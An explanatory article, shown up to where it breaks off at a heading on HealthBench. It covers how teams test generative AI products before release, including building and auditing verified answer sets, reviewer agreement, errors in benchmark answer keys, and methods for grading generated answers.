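# Testing generative AI products before release: verified answers, metrics and coverage of users and situations

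## What does pre-release testing of a generative AI product involve?

Pre-release testing of a generative AI product means running the product on prepared inputs, judging the outputs, and using the results to decide whether to release it to the public. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Most of these products are built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Customer-service chatbots are a familiar example, but hospitals also use such products to summarise medical reports, and banks use them to draft emails to clients.

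Many organisations that build these products rent access to a model that another company trained, then add their own instructions, documents, safeguards and interface. Testing is therefore often done by teams that can do little to change the model but are responsible for how the whole product behaves.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional software test checks that a given input produces the one correct output. If someone enters an income of £30,000, a tax calculator must return the same correct figure every time. Programmers write thousands of these tests, run them after every change, and expect them all to pass.

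That routine depends on repeatability. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that generative systems involve chance, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A single good answer shows that the product can get a question right, but not how often it will. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends repeating at least part of a test several times to see whether the scores are consistent.

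Correct output is also less strictly defined than in a tax calculator. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, found that many different outputs could be equally acceptable for one request. One interviewee said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?" Another complained that engineers expected the system to pass every test question, when 63 failures on a hard set might simply show its limits.

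Users can type anything into a generative AI product. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers often make generative systems open-ended on purpose, which makes it hard to define in advance what a test should measure. A team cannot list every possible input, so it has to choose a sample and argue that the sample resembles what people will ask.

In its guidance for developers, Microsoft still recommends ordinary tests for the parts of a product that run on fixed code, such as the logic that routes a request or formats data, and for speed and security under load.

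### Testing a model and testing a product

Suppose a government department builds a chatbot around an LLM to advise people on welfare benefits. The department adds written instructions ("answer only questions about benefits, in plain English"), a search step that fetches pages of official guidance and passes them to the model, a filter that blocks harmful content, and a chat window. Engineers call the search step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

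To test the model alone, the team could use a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and history. A high score would be a reason to pick that model over another, but the test would miss faults in other parts of the product that also affect users. For example, the search step might fetch last year's payment rates, or the filter might block a woman who mentions domestic violence that is relevant to her claim.

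The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a shop's chatbot. The same tendency to fabricate may lead a general-purpose model to invent a historical fact and a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy.

A product can also give a right answer despite a fault, for instance when the search step fetches irrelevant pages but the model answers correctly without them. IMDA therefore pairs output testing, which judges only what the user would see, with component testing, which examines the product's parts. A tester can try a part in isolation, or remove it and see how the results change.

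Sources use "testing" and "evaluation" differently. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK cross-government framework, uses "testing" only for the whole system and "evaluation" only for the model, while *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) refers to model-level and product-level evaluation. Here is a consistent set of terms, applied to the benefits chatbot.

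| Term | Meaning | In the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The whole system a user meets: the model with its instructions, retrieved documents, tools, safeguards and interface | The chat window and everything behind it |
| Test case | One input, with any context it needs, and a statement of what a good output is | "I work 12 hours a week. Can I still claim?", with the points a good answer must make |
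| Verified answer | An answer or list of required facts that qualified people have checked and that graders compare outputs with | The rules on hours and income, as a benefits adviser has confirmed them |
| Verified set | A curated, versioned collection of test cases with verified answers; practitioners often say "golden dataset" | 300 such questions, with a new version whenever the rules change |
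| Grader | Whatever scores an output: a person, a rule, a similarity measure or another model | An adviser who marks each answer |
| Model grader | A language model that does the grading; practitioners often say "LLM judge" | A second model that looks for the required facts |
| Metric | A number that a team computes from graded outputs | The share of answers that are correct |
| Release threshold | The value of a metric that a product must reach before release | 95% correct |
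| Subgroup result | A metric for one group of users, language or type of use | The share correct for questions in Welsh |
| Usage scenario | A combination of user, goal, context and form of input | A carer typing on a phone about a missed payment |
| Edge case | A legitimate but rare or difficult input at the limits of what the product is meant to handle | A claimant who moved abroad halfway through a claim |
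| Regression | A case that an earlier version handled correctly and a newer one gets wrong | A question about savings that fails after a change to the instructions |

### Four choices behind a test

*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on a testing pilot in Singapore, divides test design into four choices: the risks that matter, the metrics, the input data and the grader.

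For the benefits chatbot, the most important risk is probably a wrong statement about what someone can claim, because a person who believes it may lose money. The department might care less about a clumsy sentence. Which risks matter most depends on the product's setting, so the team can't decide this from a general list of AI risks.

Testers next choose a metric. "Accurate" could mean that an answer contains nothing false or that it leaves out nothing important, and an answer can easily pass under one definition and fail under the other. The AI Verify Foundation found the same ambiguity in a common metric called "faithfulness", which can measure whether the source documents support the answer or only whether they contradict it.

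The inputs might come from the department's telephone records, from advisers who write questions by hand, or from a model that generates variations on a few real questions. The department may add hostile inputs to see whether someone can trick the chatbot. Among graders, a benefits adviser gives the most trustworthy marks but can read only a limited number of answers a day. A simple rule can check that the right sum of money appears in an answer. A model can grade thousands of free-text answers, but people then have to check its marks.

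A score is only meaningful once someone has decided what score is good enough. Van der Maden and colleagues treat this as a separate decision that involves judging how much failure is acceptable.

### From prototype to launch

Testing usually begins informally, with developers typing questions into a rough prototype, reading the answers and adjusting the instructions. The faults they notice suggest what to test for, and people who know the subject can help them turn those faults into a first batch of test cases. IMDA suggests starting with a small sample to find early problems before building the full set. The UK framework calls for teams to start even earlier, at the planning stage, with a risk assessment and target values for the main metrics. It also calls for more thorough testing where a failure could do more harm.

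During development, the team reruns its test cases after each change to compare versions and catch regressions. Many teams also try red-teaming, which means deliberately probing the product for unsafe or unwanted behaviour. The main pre-release test comes once all the parts and safeguards are in place, because only then does the product behave as it will for users. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to access the product the same way users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but in an isolated environment. Isolation keeps a test of a refund assistant, for example, from sending real refunds.

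If the results satisfy whoever decides on release, the product can go out in stages. Every team Nahar and colleagues interviewed released its product this way. Microsoft gives a new release to successive audiences, or "rings", before the public gets it, and some customers try products early under confidentiality agreements. Faults found during these stages or after launch can become new test cases.

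### What the Singapore pilot recorded

Most organisations don't follow this sequence so neatly. The Global AI Assurance Pilot provides a detailed public record of how testing goes in practice. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had generative AI products with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Germany and the United States.

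Each product had to use at least one LLM or similar model and be live or heading for launch, which excluded demonstrations. A firm other than the builder or deployer had to test both the product and its underlying model. Twelve of the products served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. In twelve, the output went through a person before it had any effect.

Sixteen of the 17 products were already live, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how products are tested than about how launch decisions are made. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report cannot show whether the products did well.

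Its counts of products are as follows; one product could fall under several entries in each column.

| Main risks | Sources of inputs | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable output: 15 | Simulated scenarios: 10 | Model graders: 14 |
| Breach of regulations or compliance rules: 9 | The product's own test data: 9 | People: 13 |
| Harmful content: 9 | Red-teaming: 7 | Fixed rules: 10 |
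| Damage to reputation: 5; unfair bias: 5 | Public benchmarks: 5 | Smaller models: 4 |

In the report's summary, the products' own test data ranks first among the sources, but in its chart simulated scenarios are slightly ahead. Off-the-shelf benchmarks come last in both. Testers used benchmarks for risks that many products share, such as toxic language or data leaks, but not to check whether answers drawn from a deployer's own documents were accurate and complete, although most deployers had ranked accuracy as the top risk.

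Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, though two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The most common difficulty, which affected 13 of the 17 pairs, was finding or generating suitable test data. Five pairs struggled with technical access or speed, five with confidentiality, and three with getting the same result twice. IMDA drew on this experience for its *Starter Kit*. According to the OECD, a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025.

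### What practitioners do without specialist testers

The firms in the pilot specialize in testing AI. Most product teams have no such help, and the evidence on them comes from surveys and interviews. In the earlier work at Microsoft, Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878; 332 replied, and 182 of those answered the part about LLMs. Of these respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% said that teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% said that proper evaluation was lacking. About half had tried model graders. The figures are a rough picture of practice in 2024, because the response rate was under 3% and the survey covered a single, very well-resourced company.

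Van der Maden and colleagues looked beyond one company, interviewing 19 people who build or assess LLM products in organisations with anywhere from fewer than five staff to more than 500. Six were researchers, and the others were designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Two of the authors independently coded three transcripts, then agreed on a shared scheme and applied it to the rest. In summarising the Microsoft survey, they misreport two of its numbers, giving 76.6% as the share of effort that went into manual testing and 36.3% as the share of teams that did have proper evaluation.

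The study sorts these people's work into ten practices. Four involve running tests: informal checks (described by 12 of the 19), user feedback (17), expert judgement (15) and automated tests (13). Three involve designing tests: turning vague qualities into criteria (14), choosing metrics (14) and building reusable toolkits (11). The remaining three are organizational work that accounts of testing tend to leave out. Thirteen people described sessions to agree with colleagues on what quality meant, ten had to argue for time and money to test at all, and six documented their methods for later use.

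Practitioners call the informal checks "vibe checks". Someone tries the product, reads the output and forms an impression. Only three of the participants could explain at all clearly what they did. The checks can be laborious. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether the lines sounded like a real person, and entered scores out of ten in a huge spreadsheet.

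Nobody in the study ran a full suite of public benchmarks on a product, which agrees with the Singapore counts. Testers used model graders on 14 of the 17 products in the Singapore pilot, but only three of the study's 19 interviewees used them. Model graders were probably less common among ordinary teams in early 2025 than the pilot suggests, because the specialist firms in the pilot already have the tools and know how to calibrate them.

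### Scores that do not show what to fix

Seventeen of the 19 said they had test results but could not work out what to change, which the study calls the "results-actionability gap".

Sometimes a test result is too vague to act on. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the tone of the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. In other cases the result is precise but has too many possible causes. If the benefits chatbot scores 60% on accuracy, the problem may be the search step, the wording of the instructions, the model, or some combination, and a change that improves answers to one kind of question may worsen answers to another.

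The gap affects release decisions. One participant asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 on groundedness, the degree to which answers rest on the supplied documents. The best reply was that the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described teams that learned of problems late and launched anyway.

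Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding, for each component, what failure is most likely, how the team will detect it and what the team can adjust. They also advise keeping a log of observations and changing one thing at a time. Testing components separately also helps locate the cause of a failure. If the benefits chatbot's search step fetched the right page and the answer was still wrong, the team can rule out the search step. These remedies are sensible, but the study did not test them. They come from related literature and from what some interviewees said had worked for them.

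### Are informal checks a stage to outgrow?

In *Stop "vibe testing" your LLMs. It's time for real evals* (2025), Wiltberger, a product manager at Google Labs, argues that developers should replace informal testing with proper evaluations. He describes developers who change a prompt and feel that the output has improved, but have no way of knowing whether it has. The post promotes Google's own testing tool. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is less critical of informal testing. In its engineering advice of January 2026, it says that manual testing and intuition can get a team surprisingly far at first, but start to fail once the product is in use and growing.

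Van der Maden and colleagues see such checks as a necessary adaptation to what LLMs are like, rather than a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Teams apply a general-purpose model to a specific setting that no existing benchmark covers. Outputs vary, and users can legitimately disagree about which is best, so there may be no single right answer to score against. As a result, familiar metrics fail to track what users experience, and new testing frameworks take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth. They therefore argue that researchers should help teams make their informal judgements more systematic instead of trying to replace them.

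The interviews show that people rely on informal checks and value them, but they can't support a stronger claim because they include no comparison between products released after informal checks and products that were formally tested. The last condition, the effort of learning new tools, could matter less as the tools improve. Whatever the product, informal checks are also bad at detecting changes that spoil a small share of answers. If a change to the benefits chatbot spoils three answers in every hundred, a developer who tries ten questions at random will see nothing wrong about three times in four.

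The claim that people still need to read answers once a team has proper tests is better supported. Someone has to notice that an answer is patronising before anyone can count patronising answers. The consultant Hamel Husain, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. He tells teams to expect most of that effort to go into looking at failures rather than into automated checks.

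## How is a set of verified answers built, and how often is it wrong?

A team that reads its product's failures will usually find some in which the product was right and the verified answer was wrong. Someone may have misread the rules, the rules may have changed, or the question may have had a second good answer that nobody wrote down. Careful construction prevents many of these mistakes, but audits published in 2025 and 2026 found faults even in items that several experts had approved.

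### Collecting the questions

Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes in detail how one team began. Propel is a US company that builds software for people on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a food benefit. Before the team wrote any test code, a colleague who knew the programme's rules put questions to many models and took notes on the answers. Some questions asked for a plain fact, such as the income limit for a household of two. Others described a practical problem, such as a payment that hadn't arrived, or concerned rules that vary by state. The colleague also asked questions that a state agency and a claimant's lawyer might answer differently.

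The notes suggested where to test harder. Propel then wrote questions, starting with factual ones because they are easy to check and other answers depend on them. For example, an assistant that has the income limit wrong can't tell someone whether to appeal when the state refuses their claim because of income.

Once a product is in trial use, its users supply more realistic questions than its developers can invent. In its safety guidance for developers, Google names product logs as a source of test inputs. The team should remove personal details from these questions but keep the spelling mistakes and muddled wording, since the product will have to handle them.

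### Writing and checking the answers

For each question, an expert writes down what a good answer must contain and records the source document, its date and the relevant page. A short list of required facts usually works better than a sample paragraph, because the product may word the same facts in many ways.

A second expert then answers the question without seeing the first expert's answer, because it is easy to approve a plausible answer without checking it properly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar precaution in an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Five engineers examined each suspect task and formed their own judgement before reading the conclusions of an automated analysis. Disagreements went to further review.

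If two experts disagree, a third can check the source, decide, and record the reason. Sometimes the question itself is flawed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions to use, although their answers differed by a factor of four. The expert reviewer kept the question and added the missing convention.

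### Measuring how well reviewers agree

Two reviewers who mark draft answers as correct or incorrect will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers check 100 draft answers. Each marks 80 as correct, and they agree on 90. If each had marked answers at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen "correct" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "incorrect" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is the sum of these, 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

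Reviewers can reach the same 90% agreement without agreeing on any of the wrong answers. If each had marked 95 of the 100 answers as correct, each would have rejected five, and none of the rejected answers would have been the same. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, and kappa would fall slightly below zero. This is a real risk when most draft answers are right, because the reviewers' main job is to find the few that are wrong.

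In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, discourages reporting overall agreement alone. Overall agreement can look good even when agreement on the positive or the negative cases is very low. A team can follow this advice by publishing the full count of who accepted and rejected what.

A low kappa often means that the question or the marking instructions are unclear. A high kappa shows that the reviewers agree, but they may still agree on a wrong answer, as when two benefits advisers both give last year's rate.

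### Questions with several right answers, or none

Propel's favourite test question asks for the SNAP asset limit, the most a household can have in savings and still qualify. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), the agriculture department's notice to state agencies, puts it at $3,000 from October 2026, or $4,750 for a household with a member who is disabled or at least 60. But when Propel wrote about the question in early 2025, only 13 states still generally applied the limit. Someone with $10,000 in the bank who read only the federal figure might never apply. Propel therefore counts an answer as good only if it explains that savings don't affect eligibility for most people. A team building a tool for officials in one of the 13 states could reasonably require a different answer.

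A set of verified answers should also record simple differences of wording. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examines sets of short questions about images. On one set, it used a model to re-read the answers that automatic scoring had rejected, and the model accepted between 28% and 48% of them, depending on which system had produced the answers. A more flexible grader would accept some of these answers, but a list of acceptable variants helps any grader.

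Teams often discover variants of a verified answer only after they see a product's output. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. After the final runs, they noticed that two questions had not fully specified a convention, and they allowed for the choices they had seen in the agents' answers. That amendment was reasonable, but regularly adding variants this way is risky because a team that wants to launch may start accepting whatever its product produces. An expert should decide whether a variant is acceptable without knowing which version of the product wrote it.

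For some questions, the right response is to decline to answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a set of medical calculations in which some questions had no valid answer. One question involved applying a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The paper proposes keeping such questions and changing the verified answer to "N/A", so that a system gets credit for recognising that it can't answer.

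A product should usually say more than "N/A". Propel writes what it calls safe fallback responses, such as advice to contact the person's caseworker. It also treats an unnecessary refusal as a serious fault in its assistant, because the person may then spend an hour on hold to the agency. A verified set therefore needs some questions that look sensitive but deserve an answer. Otherwise, a product could score well by refusing every difficult question.

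### Answers that expire

When Propel wrote its tests in February 2025, the maximum SNAP payment for one person was $292 a month. The Miami Herald reported that it rose to $298 for the year starting October 2025, and the USDA notice sets it at $306 in most of the country from October 2026. A test that still looked for "$292" would now fail an up-to-date product and pass one that relied on old information.

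The remedy is to record when each answer stops being valid and who will replace it. A complete record for this question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the most a single person can get from SNAP? |
| Required fact | $306 a month in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. |
| Acceptable variants | "306 dollars"; an answer that adds the rates for other places, such as $496 in Hawaii |
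| Known wrong answers | $292 or $298 given as the current rate |
| Source | USDA memorandum of 21 August 2026, table of maximum monthly allotments |
| Valid | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 |
| Checked by | Names of both reviewers, with dates |
| Version | 3 (version 2 said $298) |

Old versions of the set are worth keeping because without them testers can't tell whether a score changed because of the product or because of the set. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that the answers in public benchmarks tend not to be updated after release, and that people who build new benchmarks from old ones copy the mistakes.

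### Can a model write the set?

Experts are expensive, and a model can produce hundreds of questions and answers in minutes. Microsoft suggests using synthetic (software-generated) data where the real examples lack variety. Generating questions this way is fairly safe. A model can rewrite a real question as a worried parent or someone with little English might ask it, and the expert's verified answer still applies as long as the facts stay the same. Someone should still read a sample, because a small change of wording can change the right answer.

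Model-written answers are riskier. GPT-4 helped derive the verified answers in the clinical set that *Scalable Stewardship* examines. In one case it apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that no living patient could have. In another, faulty code counted one value twice in a score of how conscious a patient was. A doctor who worked through the calculation would have caught either mistake, but a reader skimming a list of plausible numbers could miss them.

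The verified answers and the product's answers may also contain the same mistake if they come from the same model or closely related models. The test will then record that mistake as a success.

Models are more useful for finding suspect answers that people then check. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a separate model audited a set of 1,533 items about people's long-running conversations and flagged 443 as significantly doubtful. People who read the flagged items confirmed a defect in between half and three-quarters of them, depending on the group. Accepting all the model's corrections would therefore have damaged many sound items. The first instructions to the auditing model were also faulty, and correcting them removed hundreds of flags.

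### Keeping part of the set hidden

Developers improve a product by looking at the cases it fails. If they keep adjusting its instructions until it passes the same 300 questions, the score will rise faster than the product improves. A team can avoid this by keeping some of the questions, called held-out data, from the developers. The department with the benefits chatbot might give its developers 200 questions and keep the other 100 for the release test.

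For its most formal safety tests, Google has a group outside the development team run the evaluation on strictly managed data, and developers hear only the general findings. A small team may not have enough people for a separate group, but one person can keep the file of hidden cases. If developers need to see a hidden case to fix a serious fault, the team should move that case to the open set and replace it with a new one.

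Answers can also leak into a model's training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined leading models on this well-known set of programming tasks and found that all of them could reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the question for at least some tasks. While solving one task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the published release notes a setting that the tests required but the task description did not include.

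OpenAI advises people who post test sets online to protect them with a password. It also recommends adding canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that let model developers find a file and exclude it from training data. A private set is less exposed, but a developer may still paste test questions into the product's instructions as examples, or save the spreadsheet of answers where the product's search step can find it.

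It is hard to guarantee that test answers stay secret, even with planning. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors not to publish their solutions in the near future, and believed that no answer was public when they ran the tests. But some contributors had used AI tools while solving the problems, so the researchers could not rule out a leak.

### What audits have found

Some errors in answer keys are obvious on inspection. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) quotes an MMLU question about which of four events is a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things. The key marks the destruction of the ozone layer as correct, but the right answer is a sudden fall in the supply of animals for food.

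Expert review reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of faulty tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Each task requires a change to a real program, and automated tests check whether the change works, so the tests serve as the verified answer.

In its 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task had not specified. One test required a function with a particular name, although a solution could work under any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

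The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had struggled with them, and faulty tasks are more likely to be among those. It amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it later audited that set too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of those tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so limited that incomplete work could pass.

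The answers in *TheoPhysEval* came from specialists working in their own fields, but several contained subtle errors. Chandra and colleagues at first counted several correct answers from GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system they tested, as wrong. They found the errors in the original solutions when they consulted the experts, and in each of these cases the corrected solution matched Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

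Ansari and colleagues had faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, audit six sets of physics questions. Of 308 apparent failures, they attributed 194 to the question or its verified answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. For four of the sets, they looked only at questions on which every attempt had failed, so these totals don't show how many faults the sets contain overall. They examined all 50 questions in a fifth set, CMT-Benchmark, which gives a better idea of how common faults are. They repaired 29 of those questions and discarded one.

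Medical question sets have similar problems. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a model to audit the answer keys of public sets. After a second review, the model still flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed. Only 18 of the 65 had a plainly wrong key, and most of the others were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. No clinician has settled these cases yet, so the numbers are provisional.

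The table compares audits whose selection of items is known.

| Set | Items audited | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 screened automatically, suspect ones reviewed in depth | About 30% of the set |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 |
| Medical questions | 107 that every model missed | 65, according to a model |

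Some errors get through because reviewers check answers too quickly. The research company FutureHouse estimated that published studies contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a famous set of very hard questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, did its own check and estimated the rate at 18%.

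All of these are public benchmarks, and most contain very hard questions. A private set about benefit rates should be easier to get right, but far fewer people will read it and notice a mistake. Even school-level material can contain errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked a high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions and found that two of the answers in the key were wrong.

### What wrong keys do to a score

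Suppose 4% of the verified answers are wrong, the product is right 92% of the time, and its mistakes never match a wrong verified answer. The product then passes a case only when both its answer and the verified answer are right, which happens about 88% of the time (0.92 × 0.96). In another 3.7% of cases, the product is right but the test marks it wrong because the verified answer is wrong. These cases make up nearly a third of the 11.7% that the product appears to fail.

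The share grows as the product improves, because real mistakes become rarer while the faults in the key stay where they are.

| Product is really right | Measured score | Apparent failures that are faults of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.2% | 9% |
| 80% | 76.8% | 14% |
| 92% | 88.3% | 32% |
| 99% | 95.0% | 80% |

A set of verified answers can realistically have an error rate of 4%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, notes that errors in the answer key limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a widely used test, to about 96%. With such a key and a release threshold of 95%, a product would have to be right about 99% of the time to pass. Developers of a good product would also spend most of their time investigating correct answers that were marked wrong, and might make the product worse by training it to match the key.

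Errors in the verified answers distort comparisons between versions less than they distort the scores themselves. If the true accuracy rises from 88% to 92%, the measured score rises by 3.8 points instead of 4. But a single wrong verified answer can still make an improvement look like a regression. This happens when someone updates the chatbot's documents with the new benefit rate and the verified answer still has the old one.

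Wrong keys can also hide failures. Suppose the same product is tested with the same 4% of wrong keys, but on half of those items it makes exactly the mistake in the key, perhaps because both answers came from the same outdated page. The measured score is now 92%, which matches the true figure only because two wrong answers in every hundred pass and two right answers fail.

### Re-checking disputed answers fairly

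A team can re-examine the failures and correct the key wherever the product turns out to be right. This finds many errors quickly, but it can only raise the score. In the last example, the team would find the two correct answers that had failed but miss the two wrong answers that had passed. The score would rise from 92% to 94%, although the product would still be right only 92% of the time.

Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, in which investigators use a third test to settle only the cases where a new test and an older one disagree. The FDA advises against using results revised this way because two tests that agree may both be wrong. It says investigators can get an unbiased estimate only if they also use a trusted standard to re-check at least some of the cases where the tests agreed. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* also reports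 that experts usually advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

For a product team, this means re-checking a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. The sample has to be reasonably large, because with 300 cases and the error rates above, six of the 276 passes would be false and a sample of 50 would contain about one of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal included 60 questions that every model had solved, and their auditing model flagged none of them. This is some evidence that it wasn't flagging questions at random, but a model may well miss a mistake that twelve other models also made.

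The reviewer should see the product's answer and the verified answer side by side, in random order and without labels, and decide between them using the source. It helps to agree in advance how much evidence is needed to change a verified answer. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a set of questions about long documents, sensibly left the verified answer unchanged in about 95 cases where a capable system disagreed with it but the editors could not prove it wrong. They documented these disputes. They also acknowledge that their corrections came from questions that one system had failed, and that only a random audit could show how many errors the whole set contains.

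After the review, the team should use the corrected set to rescore every version it wants to compare, and report each version's old score next to its new one.

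## How is a generated answer compared with a verified one?

A product rarely repeats a verified answer word for word, so the grader has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. Some methods compare words, some compare facts, and some use a second model to judge.

Suppose a state agency is testing an assistant for its staff, in a state that still applies the SNAP asset limit. One question asks what the limit is. The verified answer is "The limit is $3,000, or $4,750 if someone in the household is disabled or at least 60." The product might give any of these answers:

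| Type of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Reworded | "Most households can have up to $3,000 in savings; those with a disabled member or anyone aged 60 or over can have $4,750." |
| Wrong figure | "The limit is $3,000, or $4,250 if someone in the household is disabled or at least 60." |
| Incomplete | "The limit is $3,000." |

### Comparing words

Exact match passes an answer only if it is identical to the verified one. All three answers fail, including the reworded one, which is correct. The method works well for multiple-choice letters, dates and single figures, where a short list of variants covers every acceptable form.

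Word overlap gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the product's words that also appear in the verified answer, and recall is the share of the verified answer's words that appear in the product's. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The verified answer has 17 words if each sum of money counts as one.

| Answer | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
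|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 23 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong figure | 17 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Incomplete | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The answer with the wrong figure gets by far the highest score, and the correct but reworded answer gets the lowest. BLEU and ROUGE, two families of metrics for translations and summaries, work on the same principle. ROUGE-2, for example, counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a generated answer shares with the verified one. The reworded answer shares none and scores zero, while the wrong one scores 0.88.

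Embeddings are meant to handle rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The reworded answer should score much better when embeddings are compared. But the wrong answer differs from the verified one by a single digit, so its embedding will probably be even closer to the verified answer's.

Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, compared these methods on clinical notes, using software they built at NHS England. They had a model write three new versions of notes from doctor–patient conversations: one with the same meaning, one with minor changes of content, and one with major changes. A good method should give lower scores the more the meaning changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that order, ROUGE-2 averaged 0.049, ROUGE-1 (single words) 0.323, and BERTScore, which uses embeddings,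 0.431. The best model grader averaged 0.999. However, this test is fairly easy because the three versions differ so much, and a grader could pass it and still miss one wrong digit.

The comparison method also affected which system looked best. Of the six models that Dejl and Pearson tested, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first by ROUGE-1 and last by the best model grader.

### Comparing facts

With a checklist, the grader looks for each fact the answer should contain. For the asset question, the required facts are the general limit, the higher limit, and who gets the higher limit. The reworded answer has all three, the answer with the wrong figure has two, and the incomplete answer has one.

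This result is better than the one from word overlap, but the wrong answer still scores higher than the incomplete one. An official who reads only "$3,000" may look up the exceptions, while one who reads "$4,250" will probably turn away a disabled applicant with $4,500. A rubric can reflect this difference by assigning points to each criterion and deducting points for harmful mistakes.

| Criterion | Points | Reworded | Wrong figure | Incomplete |
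|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $3,000 as the general limit | +5 | Met | Met | Met |
| Gives $4,750 as the higher limit | +5 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Explains who gets the higher limit | +3 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Gives a wrong limit | −8 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Score out of 13 | | 13 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 5 (38%) |

The benefits expert who wrote the verified answer is the right person to set the points. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) used this approach in medicine by deriving weighted criteria from clinicians' verified answers.

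Someone still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. A simple rule can check for "$3,000" and "$4,750", but it would pass an answer that swapped the two figures. Most teams with many free-text answers therefore use a model grader. It can apply a checklist or rubric, or compare the answer with the verified one and give a single verdict of right or wrong. With a single verdict, the team has to tell the grader whether an incomplete answer should pass.

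### How HealthBench scores an answer

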